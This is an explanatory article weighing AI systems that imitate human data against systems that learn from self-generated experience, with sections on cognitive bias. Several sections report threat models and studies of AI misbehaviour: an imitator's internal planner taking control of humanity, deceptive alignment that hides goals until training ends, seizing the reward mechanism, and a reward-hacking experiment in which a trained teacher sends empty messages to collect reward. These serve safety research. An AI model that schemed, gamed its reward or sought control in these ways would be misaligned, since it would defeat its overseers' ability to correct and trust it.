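# Should AI be modelled on human thinking? Human-based systems, systems that learn without human data, and the removal of human biases

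## Human data, self-generated data and cognitive bias

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn most of their behaviour from data, which can come from people or from the system's own activity. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, starts from an enormous amount of human writing, while a program that plays chess or Go can start from the rules alone and improve by playing against itself. Researchers disagree about which source future systems should rely on, partly because a system that learns only from people may have trouble surpassing them. They also disagree about safety, since a machine that resembles people, or knows a great deal about them, could be more or less dangerous than one that does not. A related dispute is whether builders should try to remove the systematic errors of human judgement that come with human data.

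### Prediction, and trial and error

Imitation learning means training a system to predict or reproduce what a person would do in a given situation. The trainer collects records of what people did, presents the system with the situations they faced, and adjusts it until it gives a high probability to their actions. Pretraining, the first stage in making a language model, applies this method to text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word the writer used. If the passage is "she put the kettle on to make" and the next word is "tea", a model that gave "tea" a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69, and a model that gave it 0.05 gets 3.00. The program changes the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the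 penalty, then repeats the process for the next word, over more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The model is trained to predict the writer's next word whether or not what the writer said is true, so where most writers make the same mistake, a model gets the lowest penalty by predicting that mistake.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) distinguishes imitation from prediction, though the two are closely related. An imitator reproduces the sort of person whose records it learned from. A predictor can also estimate what people it has never seen would write under a given condition, including people who do not exist yet. Other work does not separate the two. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine several arguments about the dangers of imitation and do not challenge the assumption, made in two of them, that learned imitation is the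 same as predicting human actions.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. For example, a model might write ten versions of a short computer program. An automatic checker runs all ten and gives 1 to the two that work and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the choices that led to those two more likely, without anyone having to supply a correct answer. The weakness of this method is that anything the reward function leaves out has no effect on what the system learns.

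Trial and error does not by itself remove people from the training, because the score can come from them. In one common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton call such a reward human "prejudgement", because the rater judges an action before seeing what it leads to. They contrast it with "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as a student's exam result or the tensile strength of a new material.

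Self-play removes more of them. In self-play, a system improves by competing or cooperating with copies of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does and it never runs out of new games. Self-play is the best-known form of self-generated training, which includes any game, task or environment that the system or another program produces without human examples.

### From a copied brain to pure self-play

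AI systems, real and proposed, differ in how closely records of people determine what they do. Whole brain emulation is at the human end of this range. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes the basic idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also matches the internal process that generates them. They describe a brain by its state x(t) and an update rule f, which turns the present state and the input I into the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A software model with its own update rule F is a simulation if its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It is an emulation only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a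 relabelling of the states. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two copies diverge, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a less strict test, in which the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise.

The distinction between imitating a person and emulating their brain matters for language models. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates it with a model trained on one person's diary. The model may convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

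Emulation of a human brain remains distant. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method had yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Human brain emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Emulating a fly brain is closer, but claims about it need care. Eon Systems says it has connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a simulated fly body, as reported in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In September 2026, several online demonstrations followed the release of a new wiring map of the male fly's nervous system. Mineault (2026) examined how they worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The demonstration in his title shows a virtual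 fly playing a rhythm game, and its maker had acknowledged that it was overtrained on a single track and did not generalise to others.

The essay *WBE and DRL* presents models fitted to brain data as a middle way between scanning and emulating a whole brain and learning everything from scratch. The aim is to capture what human brains have in common, without copying any one of them. In the essay's example, researchers record many people's brain activity while showing them a set of images, then train an artificial network on the same images, adjusting it so that its internal activity comes to resemble each person's in turn. The recordings might come from electrodes on the scalp or from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Other researchers use fMRI to build decoders that infer what a person saw or heard from their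 brain activity. The essay concedes that such methods were not necessarily the best available on any task.

Language models that have only been pretrained come next. They learn from what people wrote, without access to the brains that produced it. The leading systems of 2026 are further along, because developers pretrain them on text and then train them again by reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the cutting-edge language models of its time as reinforcement learners kept close to a purely predictive base model. Developers publish little about their training methods, so it is hard to check whether this was true of every model, but the order of the stages, human text first and then trial and error, still fits.

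A standard way to keep a model close to its pretrained base is to train it to maximise the expected reward minus β × D. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the base, and β is a number that the developer picks. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from its human text to increase its reward. Systems trained in the same two stages can therefore differ widely in how much they rely on human data. AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, relies mostly on data it generated itself. By Silver and Sutton's account, it began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking system.

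The systems that rely least on human data are game-playing systems trained only by self-play, such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any records of human games. Silver and Sutton list backgammon, chess, poker and Stratego among the other games in which self-play has equalled or beaten human performance.

Even a system that learns Go without human data depends on people, who invented the game and chose to reward winning. Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, point out that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it. Silver and Sutton similarly acknowledge in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that its experience includes people. The distinction between human and self-generated data is therefore a matter of degree, and it concerns only where a system's behaviour comes from, not how capable or safe the system is.

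### Imitating people and modelling people

A system that imitates people acts as they would. A system with a human model represents how people think, choose and approve, and may use that representation for any purpose. The two often go together, and much of the literature treats them as one. Kumar and Garrabrant use "human models" for both systems that learn human preferences and systems that copy human thought or behaviour. But they also imagine a program that models only human approval and does not imitate people. It reads descriptions of outcomes and predicts, very accurately, whether a person would approve of each.

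A system can also imitate people without much of a model of them. A network that learns to steer a car from recordings of human drivers can copy their hand movements without representing where the drivers wanted to go or what they were afraid of. A large language model is unlikely to lack such representations, because some grasp of what a writer believes and wants makes it easier to predict the next line of an argument or a love letter. A chess program trained by self-play neither imitates people nor needs to represent them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this to hold more widely, and judge an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world significantly less likely to form human models than one trained on human text and video.

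Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, argue that AI should complement people instead of replicating them. To do this, they say, an AI needs to understand people as a good colleague would, with a theory of human minds that includes their cognitive strengths and weaknesses.

### What counts as a cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard, such as logic or probability theory. The errors are systematic because they tend to go in the same direction across people, so averaging many people's judgements does not cancel them out.

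Anchoring is among the most studied cognitive biases. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 spin. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 per cent in the group that saw it stop at 65. The anchors differed by 55 points and the estimates by 20, so the estimates moved by about 0.36 of a point for every point on the wheel (20/55). A ratio of 0 would have meant that participants ignored the wheel, and a ratio of 1 that their estimates moved by as much as the number on it. The same ratio can be calculated from a language model's answers.

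In everyday speech "bias" usually means prejudice against a group of people, which is different from cognitive bias. The participants whose estimates drifted towards 65 were not being unfair to anyone. Conversely, a lender can turn away applicants from one neighbourhood by consistently applying a rule. The two kinds of bias can overlap, as when a careless generalisation feeds a stereotype, but a method that reduces one may not reduce the other.

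Statisticians use "bias" in a third sense, to mean the average gap between an estimate and the true value. If the true share of African countries had been 35 per cent, the two medians, 25 and 45, would have missed by ten points in opposite directions, and their average would have been exactly right. The statistical bias would have been zero, although the anchoring effect would still have been 20 points. AI researchers do not always say which sense they intend. Silver and Sutton warn that a system trained to imitate human thought may inherit "flawed assumptions or inherent biases", but their examples are outdated pictures of the physical world, such as animism. These are mistaken theories, not cognitive biases in the psychologist's sense.

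Every cognitive bias is measured against a standard that somebody chose. For anchoring, the standard is that an irrelevant number should not affect an estimate. But a seller's asking price tells a buyer something about what a house is worth, so moving an estimate some way towards it is good reasoning. The importance of the standard is even clearer in choices about money. A person who takes a certain £450 over an even chance of £1,000 makes a mistake by the standard of expected money, because the gamble is worth £500 on average. Yet most people get less value from each extra pound than from the one before. If the value of a sum grows with its square root, the certain £450 is worth 21.2 units and the gamble only 15.8, so the cautious choice is correct.

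### The positions and the questions between them

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction, and that the danger comes from other kinds of AI. Silver and Sutton argue that a system's own experience will become the main source of progress, because imitation alone is unlikely to take AI beyond human ability in important fields. Kumar and Garrabrant want much more practical work on safe systems that do not use human models, though they say their arguments are not meant to be decisive. Dietrich and colleagues want AI that understands people and differs from them. Those who accept human-based systems disagree about debiasing, which means changing a system or its inputs to reduce or remove a given cognitive bias. Some would correct the known errors of human judgement. Others would keep them, at least in part, because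 they fear losing something that people value or that a system needs in order to understand people.

These views part on five questions of fact and principle:

1. Does training on human text give a system motives like those of people, or only the ability to write as though it had them?
2. Do brain recordings and psychology experiments contain anything useful about people that a system cannot already get from text?
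3. Can a system that has learned without human data work well with people when it meets them?
4. Which human cognitive biases do language models pick up, and what reduces them?
5. Can anyone reliably tell a bias, which a person would want corrected, from a value, which the person would want respected?

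## The case for AI that imitates people

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who somehow gained it would cause or allow extinction. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced imitator to be a good one. They think anyone who expects otherwise should have to show, step by step, how training aimed at a safe target could miss it by so much.

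The argument is about behaviour, so it could hold even if predicting people did not give a system motives like theirs. Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitation is unlikely to lead to one outcome, in which a system makes everyone defenceless and then lets them die. A faithful imitator of people who commit fraud, build weapons or start wars would still do those things.

In a 2024 discussion of Cohen and Hutter's preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett accepted the conclusion but found the reasoning weak. He argued that the reason no human has taken over the world is that none has been able to, so there is no evidence about what people, or good imitations of them, would do if they suddenly had the power. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied that people's appetite for resources levels off, so someone with $10 million would have little wish to take risks to reach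 $10 trillion. Barnett disagreed, saying he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, if they could get it. He thought imitators are probably safe because they will not be very powerful, but that it would be unwise to rely on this in the long run.

Barnett's objection weakens the first observation more than the second. He was fairly confident that the vast majority of people would not want human extinction, though he called this an extrapolation. Geoffrey Miller challenged the second observation directly. He wrote that some people do want humanity to die out, citing radical environmental activists, and that a system could imitate them. An imitator that learned from a broad sample of people would rarely behave like this, but that rarity offers less protection than it seems to if somebody chooses among the imitator's outputs.

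Cohen and Hutter published the paper in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. Its abstract is shorter than the preprint's and no longer mentions the positive argument from poor imitation. It lists the same six objections to imitation as the preprint, which do not include Barnett's or Miller's.

### A planner inside the imitator

In most of the six objections, some part of the imitator pursues its own goal and takes over the system's behaviour. Three of them show most clearly what the replies depend on.

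Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the attention director argument in 2008. Predicting a person very well sometimes requires deciding what to attend to and think about. Those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so the part of the system that directs its attention would try to take control.

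Cohen and Hutter reply that an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, which conquest would do little to serve. Their main reply is that the attention director is unlikely to take seriously the idea that its choices affect the outside world. Every choice it has made has affected a calculation that ended in a prediction. The simplest theory that fits this history is that its choices affect only the calculation. The theory that they also affect a physical computer and, through it, the rest of the world is more complicated and explains nothing more about the past.

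A defender of the objection could answer that, to predict people, the system already needs a detailed picture of the Earth, including the computer. But that picture covers only the choices the computer actually made. To plan, the director must also work out what would follow from other choices, and Cohen and Hutter argue that linking those choices to the world always adds complexity. They accept that a hardware flaw could let a calculation accidentally affect its surroundings. But engineers work hard to prevent that, and a director that knew of no such effects would have no reason to look for them.

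This reply works only if the director's goal ends with each prediction and the director has never seen its choices affect anything outside the calculation before that point. Both are reasonable assumptions about a model that learns from a fixed set of old records. They are less safe for a system that keeps learning from a world its own outputs have changed, because a choice it makes now could make later predictions easier.

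In his 2023 rational subroutine argument, Yudkowsky claims that a system that can simulate a person working out how to achieve a goal must itself be able to do that reasoning. The reasoning would then lead to the conclusion that the best way to achieve almost anything is to gain control over people.

Cohen and Hutter answer that the argument confuses two kinds of planning. An imitator only needs to plan as people do, fairly well and somewhat lazily. It doesn't need to consider every possible use of every resource to match human records. They also point out that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. Suppose an imitator simulates a person planning to manufacture computers using a keyboard, an email account and a bank account. The planning routine takes the goal, the available actions and their effects, and produces a list of keystrokes. No computers get made unless something presses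 the keys, and the imitator uses the list only to predict what the person would do.

Developers now connect language models to keyboards, email and much else, so some of these plans take effect. The reply can still hold, since the keystrokes are still the ones a person would probably have pressed. But it holds only if the system chooses which plan to carry out solely by its resemblance to what a person would do.

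Evan Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment in 2019. Suppose a part with its own goals forms inside an imitator's network and works out that it is in training. If it made the network behave unlike a person, training would change the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and perhaps the part's goals too. The part therefore has a reason to let the network imitate people until training ends, and to pursue its own goals afterwards. During training, a deceptive imitator would score as well as an honest one. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen, and their examples came from reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter adapted the argument to imitation because many people believe it applies there too.

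They doubt that the scheming part would form the beliefs it needs. Training favours such a part only if it helps to predict people, which requires it to understand the current calculation. Believing that it runs on a computer that will still exist after the next training adjustment doesn't help with this.

They also argue that training would gradually remove the schemer. Another part of the network has to predict what a person would do, or the imitation would be poor. During training the schemer only approves that part's answer every time, which a component that always output "yes" could do just as well. The schemer's parameters would be more useful for something else, and it cannot stop training from changing them. Its only real choice is whether to approve, and that single choice cannot cancel a separate adjustment to each of its many parameters.

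Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this last argument depends on the network's architecture. If the same parameters do both the imitating and the scheming, training is less likely to remove the scheming. They expect the scheming to fade even then, just as a network that can name the artist on a recording would lose that ability if its training continued with images alone. They say this argument is not conclusive, and they put more trust in arguments that hold for any architecture.

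### Reasoning that people can follow

Cohen and Hutter would accept an imitator whose workings nobody understands, as long as it behaves like a person, but the AI company Conjecture would not. Its 2023 proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, calls for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". They would reason in steps that people can follow, and their builders would know in advance roughly what the systems could and could not do.

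Conjecture proposes to reproduce thought at the level of its logic, without copying brains by scanning them or fitting a network to recordings of their activity. Any given step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code. Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing why, which includes most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Builders would use as little Magic as possible and record where they used it. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default and requires programmers to label any code that gives up this protection.

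If a whole brain emulation were safe, it would be because people trusted the copying process. The result would still be what Conjecture calls a black box. A cognitive emulation is supposed to be safe because people understand the finished system. As a test of success, Conjecture says it should be possible to replace the people in any scheme that relies on them with cognitive emulations, without much change in how the scheme behaves.

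Conjecture also expects to largely leave out human emotions, values and desires. It regards these as mostly separable from the ability to reason, so a user could point the same system at many different tasks. This removes part of Cohen and Hutter's case for safety, which is that their imitator would not cause extinction because people would not want it to. A system with human reasoning but no human wishes has only its limits to keep it safe. Conjecture accepts that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm with such a system, and that nobody should leave one unsupervised. It wanted to use these systems to speed up research on safer and more powerful AI.

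The proposal's main weakness is that it doesn't explain how to build such a system. Conjecture withheld most technical details because it thought other developers were racing towards powerful AI. Readers asked for a concrete research plan and for reasons to expect the result to compete with ordinary deep learning. Conjecture conceded that its route was slower. It compared ordinary deep learning to AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play, and its own approach to Deep Blue, which needed a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker.

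The proposal's later history is hard to establish. Surveys of alignment research still linked to it at the end of 2023 and 2024, and the latest known post that mentions it dates from March 2025. Most of the posts that mention it are questions, criticisms and overviews by other people, and none is presented as a test of a working system. Cognitive Emulation is therefore best read as a description of what a safe system should be like, and there is no evidence yet that anyone can build one.

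### What selection does to an imitator

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR AI, compares ways of training AI by how likely the main system is to exploit the models that train or check it. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation and high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward. The main system is about equally able to exploit the other models in both cases, but it has much less incentive to do so when it is trained to imitate. The drawback of imitation, according to the paper, is that performance levels off at around that of a human. People who use AI usually want more than typical human performance, such as the best answer, the shortest proof or the most profitable plan.

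The simplest way to get better results from an imitator is to ask it for many answers and keep the best. Suppose one salesperson in 1,000 would forge a customer's signature to close a deal, and a perfect imitator does so equally often. A single contract draft from the imitator then has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a forgery. With n independent drafts, the chance that at least one contains a forgery is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

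| Drafts | Chance of at least one forgery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Now suppose that a program picks the draft it scores as most likely to close the deal, and that forged drafts score highest. With 1,000 drafts, the company ends up with a forgery about 63 per cent of the time, 632 times as often as with one draft, even though each draft is still a faithful sample of what salespeople do. A scorer that recognised and rejected forgeries would instead make the company safer than it was with a single draft. So when outputs are selected, safety depends on the scorer as well as on the imitator.

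Reinforcement learning has a similar effect without anyone drawing thousands of samples. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a derivation of the best possible solution under the standard penalty of β times the divergence from the base model:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

If the forgery earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the forgery's probability depends on the β the developer chooses. It rises from 0.1 per cent to 0.27 per cent when β is 1, to 12.9 per cent when β is 0.2, and to 95.7 per cent when β is 0.1.

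By the same formula, an action that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards, whatever its reward. If the base model gave zero probability to everything that no decent person would do, this kind of training could not produce any of it. But any real imitator is trained on data from a limited number of people in a limited number of situations, so in a new situation it has to give some probability to behaviour that the data don't rule out.

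### Reinforcement learning held close to an imitator

Cohen and Hutter studied this problem with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They found that limiting how far a system diverges from an imitator of trusted people can fail to keep the system safe, even when the people are entirely trustworthy and the imitator is as good as theory allows.

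Cohen and colleagues first show that a system can be close to an imitator without being close to the person being imitated. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A system that also takes the action once in every 1,000 opportunities has zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite because the person would never take that action.

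Their theorem assumes an ideal imitator. It considers every model of the trusted people that a computer program could express, gives more initial weight to shorter programs, and updates the weights as it observes what the people do. This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can run. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the reward only imperfectly captures what the designers want, so a system that gets close to the maximum reward would be unacceptably risky. For example, the surest way to get the maximum might be to seize control of the mechanism that gives out the reward. Finally, they assume that the system is capable enough to find such strategies.

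According to the theorem, after an event with no precedent in the system's history, there is always a way of acting that earns almost the maximum reward and diverges from the imitator by no more than a fixed amount. That amount depends mainly on how long a description the reward and the new event require, and not on how safely the trusted people behaved.

The proof works by giving each model of the trusted people a twin. The twin makes the same predictions as the original until the new event, and from then on predicts whatever earns the most reward. Until the event happens, no evidence can separate the two, so the twin loses weight only for being a longer program. If the extra instructions took 10 bits, the twin would keep at least 1/1,024 of the original's weight. A system could follow the twin's predictions at a cost in divergence of about 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,024. (A nat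 is the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural.)

Real instructions would be much longer than 10 bits because they have to include a method of planning, so the theorem is of little concern for a short conversation under a tight limit. It matters more for systems that run for a long time. If an agent writes a million words or word fragments and diverges from its base by an average of only 0.001 nats on each, the total divergence is 1,000 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence rather than the average.

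More human data helps surprisingly little. As the imitator sees more, the simplest event it has not yet seen becomes more complex to describe, which raises the penalty for switching. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to the difficulty of building self-driving cars, where enormous collections of driving data still leave out road conditions that come up all the time. Using total variation distance, a common alternative measure, doesn't help either, because they show that the system can then go wrong even if the imitator is perfect.

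They then looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which had only been pretrained. The model played a student in a conversation, and a second system, built on the same model, learned to play the teacher. After each of the student's replies, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each teacher had a divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The software enforced the budget strictly, which Cohen and colleagues consider more robust than normal industry practice.

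With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These led to empty replies from the student, which the scoring program counted as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget early to establish this pattern, and then needed almost none to maintain it. It also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards empty messages but could not maintain the pattern as reliably.

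A budget of 10 nats is enough for the trained model to always do something that the base model would do with a probability of 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the base model's training data had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing to a student making remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher was within 10 nats of the base model but more than 10 nats from the people the base model had learned to imitate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and picked the untrained teacher over the 10-nat one 84.7 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat one 88.7 per cent of the time.

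The experiment supports one part of the theory, that training for reward can easily turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would not show. It did not test whether the most rewarding strategies are usually simple, which the theory also requires. The behaviour it produced was silence, which is much less serious than a takeover, and it involved only one fairly small model with one crude reward. Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show the failure they predict. The theorem proves that a dangerous strategy exists within the limit, but not that ordinary training would find it.

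### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose there are two models and two possible actions. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator uses 0.6 and 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is the probability that it asks the person what to do. If any model in the set gives an action a probability of zero, the imitator never takes it.

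As long as the set includes the correct model of the person, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given action. A system that stays within a given divergence of the imitator therefore stays within the same divergence of the person. An ordinary imitator could not guarantee this. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

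The design comes from earlier work on systems that learn while they act. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) point out that a single early mistake by such a system can send events in a completely different direction. The paper's main result is that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, there is also a limit on how likely it is with the imitator in charge. Requests for help quickly become less frequent as the imitator learns.

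Nobody has built this imitator at a useful scale. No real computer could run the exact version, and Cohen and colleagues say that finding a practical approximation is an open problem. Training several models and using the lowest probability among them might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might fail to account for the same possibility. Even a working version would sometimes stop and wait for a person. It might also lose some of the benefits of superhuman AI, because preventing radically inhuman behaviour could rule out radically better ideas. Cohen and colleagues hope for "decently-superhuman performance" but offer no route to the best that AI could do.

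## The case for AI that learns without human data

Keeping a system close to an imitator of humans gives up some of what AI might do, and David Silver and Richard Sutton think the loss would be large. Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In an essay released in April 2025 as a preprint of a book chapter, they predict that AI will soon learn mainly from experience, meaning data that a system produces by acting in an environment and observing what happens.

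### What human data cannot supply

Silver and Sutton say that most high-quality human data, meaning data that could still improve a strong system, has either been used for training already or soon will be. People write more every day, but a model that can already do school algebra gains little from another million homework answers. Silver and Sutton also say progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing". The essay gives no measurements for either claim, and its only chart is a sketch of how much of the field's effort has gone into reinforcement learning over the years.

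Supporters of AI that learns without human data argue that more human data would not be enough, because people cannot write down what nobody knows yet, such as an undiscovered theorem. They see a similar limit in training on human ratings. If a rater scores proposed experiments by how promising they look, a system gets no credit for a good experiment that looks foolish, so it learns not to propose such experiments.

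Even so, a system that imitates people can sometimes do better than the people it learned from. Suppose three doctors each get a yes-or-no diagnosis right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A system that learned from all three and gave the majority's answer would be right 78.4 per cent of the time. Silver and Sutton do not rule out such gains, since they say only that imitation alone "likely cannot" surpass people in many fields. But combining the doctors' answers would not remove a cognitive bias that all three shared.

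Silver and Sutton propose correcting shared errors by testing ideas against the world. Physics moved from one picture of nature to the next because people ran experiments and some of their predictions failed. They warn that a system without such a check would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. Language models reason by writing out intermediate steps. Because a model can keep adding to its own text and reading it back, it can in principle carry out any computation, though not necessarily efficiently in English. A system that learned how to think by trial and error might settle on symbols or strings of numbers that people couldn't read. Their example is AlphaProof, which proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, although it still writes its proofs in a formal language that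 people designed. They acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret.

The proposed agents would go on learning for months or years. A health assistant, for instance, could follow a user's sleep and activity through wearable devices. It would build a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and correct the model when a prediction was wrong. Before suggesting a gym, it might forecast the effect on the user's heart rate, then check that forecast over the following weeks.

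Silver and Sutton present this as a partial return to older methods. Reinforcement learning had mastered many simulated worlds with precise rules and a single clear score, but it failed to carry over to open-ended, real-world problems. Language models could attempt almost anything, so the field switched to human data. They argue that the switch sacrificed a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself.

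### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known demonstration of that ability is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver's team at DeepMind published in 2017. The program started with the rules of Go and a neural network with random parameters, then repeated a loop of four steps.

1. **Network.** The network takes a board position and produces a probability p for each move, along with a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
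2. **Search.** The program explores 1,600 possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried. The share of the search that goes through each move becomes a new and usually better probability, π.
3. **Self-play game.** The program uses π to choose moves for both sides until the game ends. It then labels every position with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
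4. **Update.** Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.

Apart from a small term that discourages large parameters, the update lowers this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.5, and 1,200 of the 1,600 continuations go through it. Then π is 0.75, and the update pushes that probability up. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player won, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and the update pushes the forecast up too.

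The loop works because searching improves on the network's first guess, and the network then learns to make the better guess without searching, so the next search has a better starting point. A new network replaced the best earlier one in generating games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. That version had learned partly from human games, but it also used different networks and a different search method, so this result alone doesn't show what the human games contributed. For a cleaner comparison, the team trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in human games. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

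The network trained on human games was weaker at Go than AlphaGo Zero's network but slightly better at predicting professional players' moves. AlphaGo Zero's network picked the professional's move about half the time, a few percentage points less often than the human-trained network.

AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard opening sequences that people use, and later played its own variations more often than the standard ones. It learned ladders only late in its training, though human beginners learn this capturing pattern early. Silver and Sutton credit its successor AlphaZero with new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

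Go was an unusually favourable case for learning without human data. Its rules are exact, so a program can easily simulate millions of games, and every game has a winner. Most of the work that people want from AI has no exact simulator and no agreed way to score the results. Even in Go, the method leaves gaps, since people later found odd strategies that beat very strong programs.

### A model that sets its own tasks

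Programming resembles Go in that a computer can check the result, in this case by running the program. Andrew Zhao and colleagues used this in *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a single language model invents coding tasks and then tries to solve them.

Each task involves a short program, an input and an output, with one of them missing. The model has to predict the program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The system tests the programs the model writes on pairs it has not seen. Before the model attempts a task, a Python interpreter runs the proposed program, and the system discards it if it crashes, uses forbidden functions or gives different results on different runs. For the remaining programs, the interpreter supplies the correct answer, so no person has to look at the task.

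The same model earns rewards in both roles. As solver, it gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with penalties for answers in the wrong format. To score the proposer, the system has the model attempt the new task several times and calculates its success rate, s:

proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is above 0, and 0 if s is 0

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts at a task, the proposer earns 0.75. If it succeeds in six, the proposer earns 0.25, and if it always or never succeeds, the proposer earns nothing. The proposer therefore does best by setting tasks that the solver can only just manage. These tasks get harder as the solver improves, just as an opponent gets stronger in self-play.

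Zhao and colleagues' main model, which had 7 billion parameters, raised its average score on a set of coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6, and on a set of mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. The average of the two scores rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, even though earlier models of this kind had trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. The models were small even for 2025, so the improvements are more informative than the scores.

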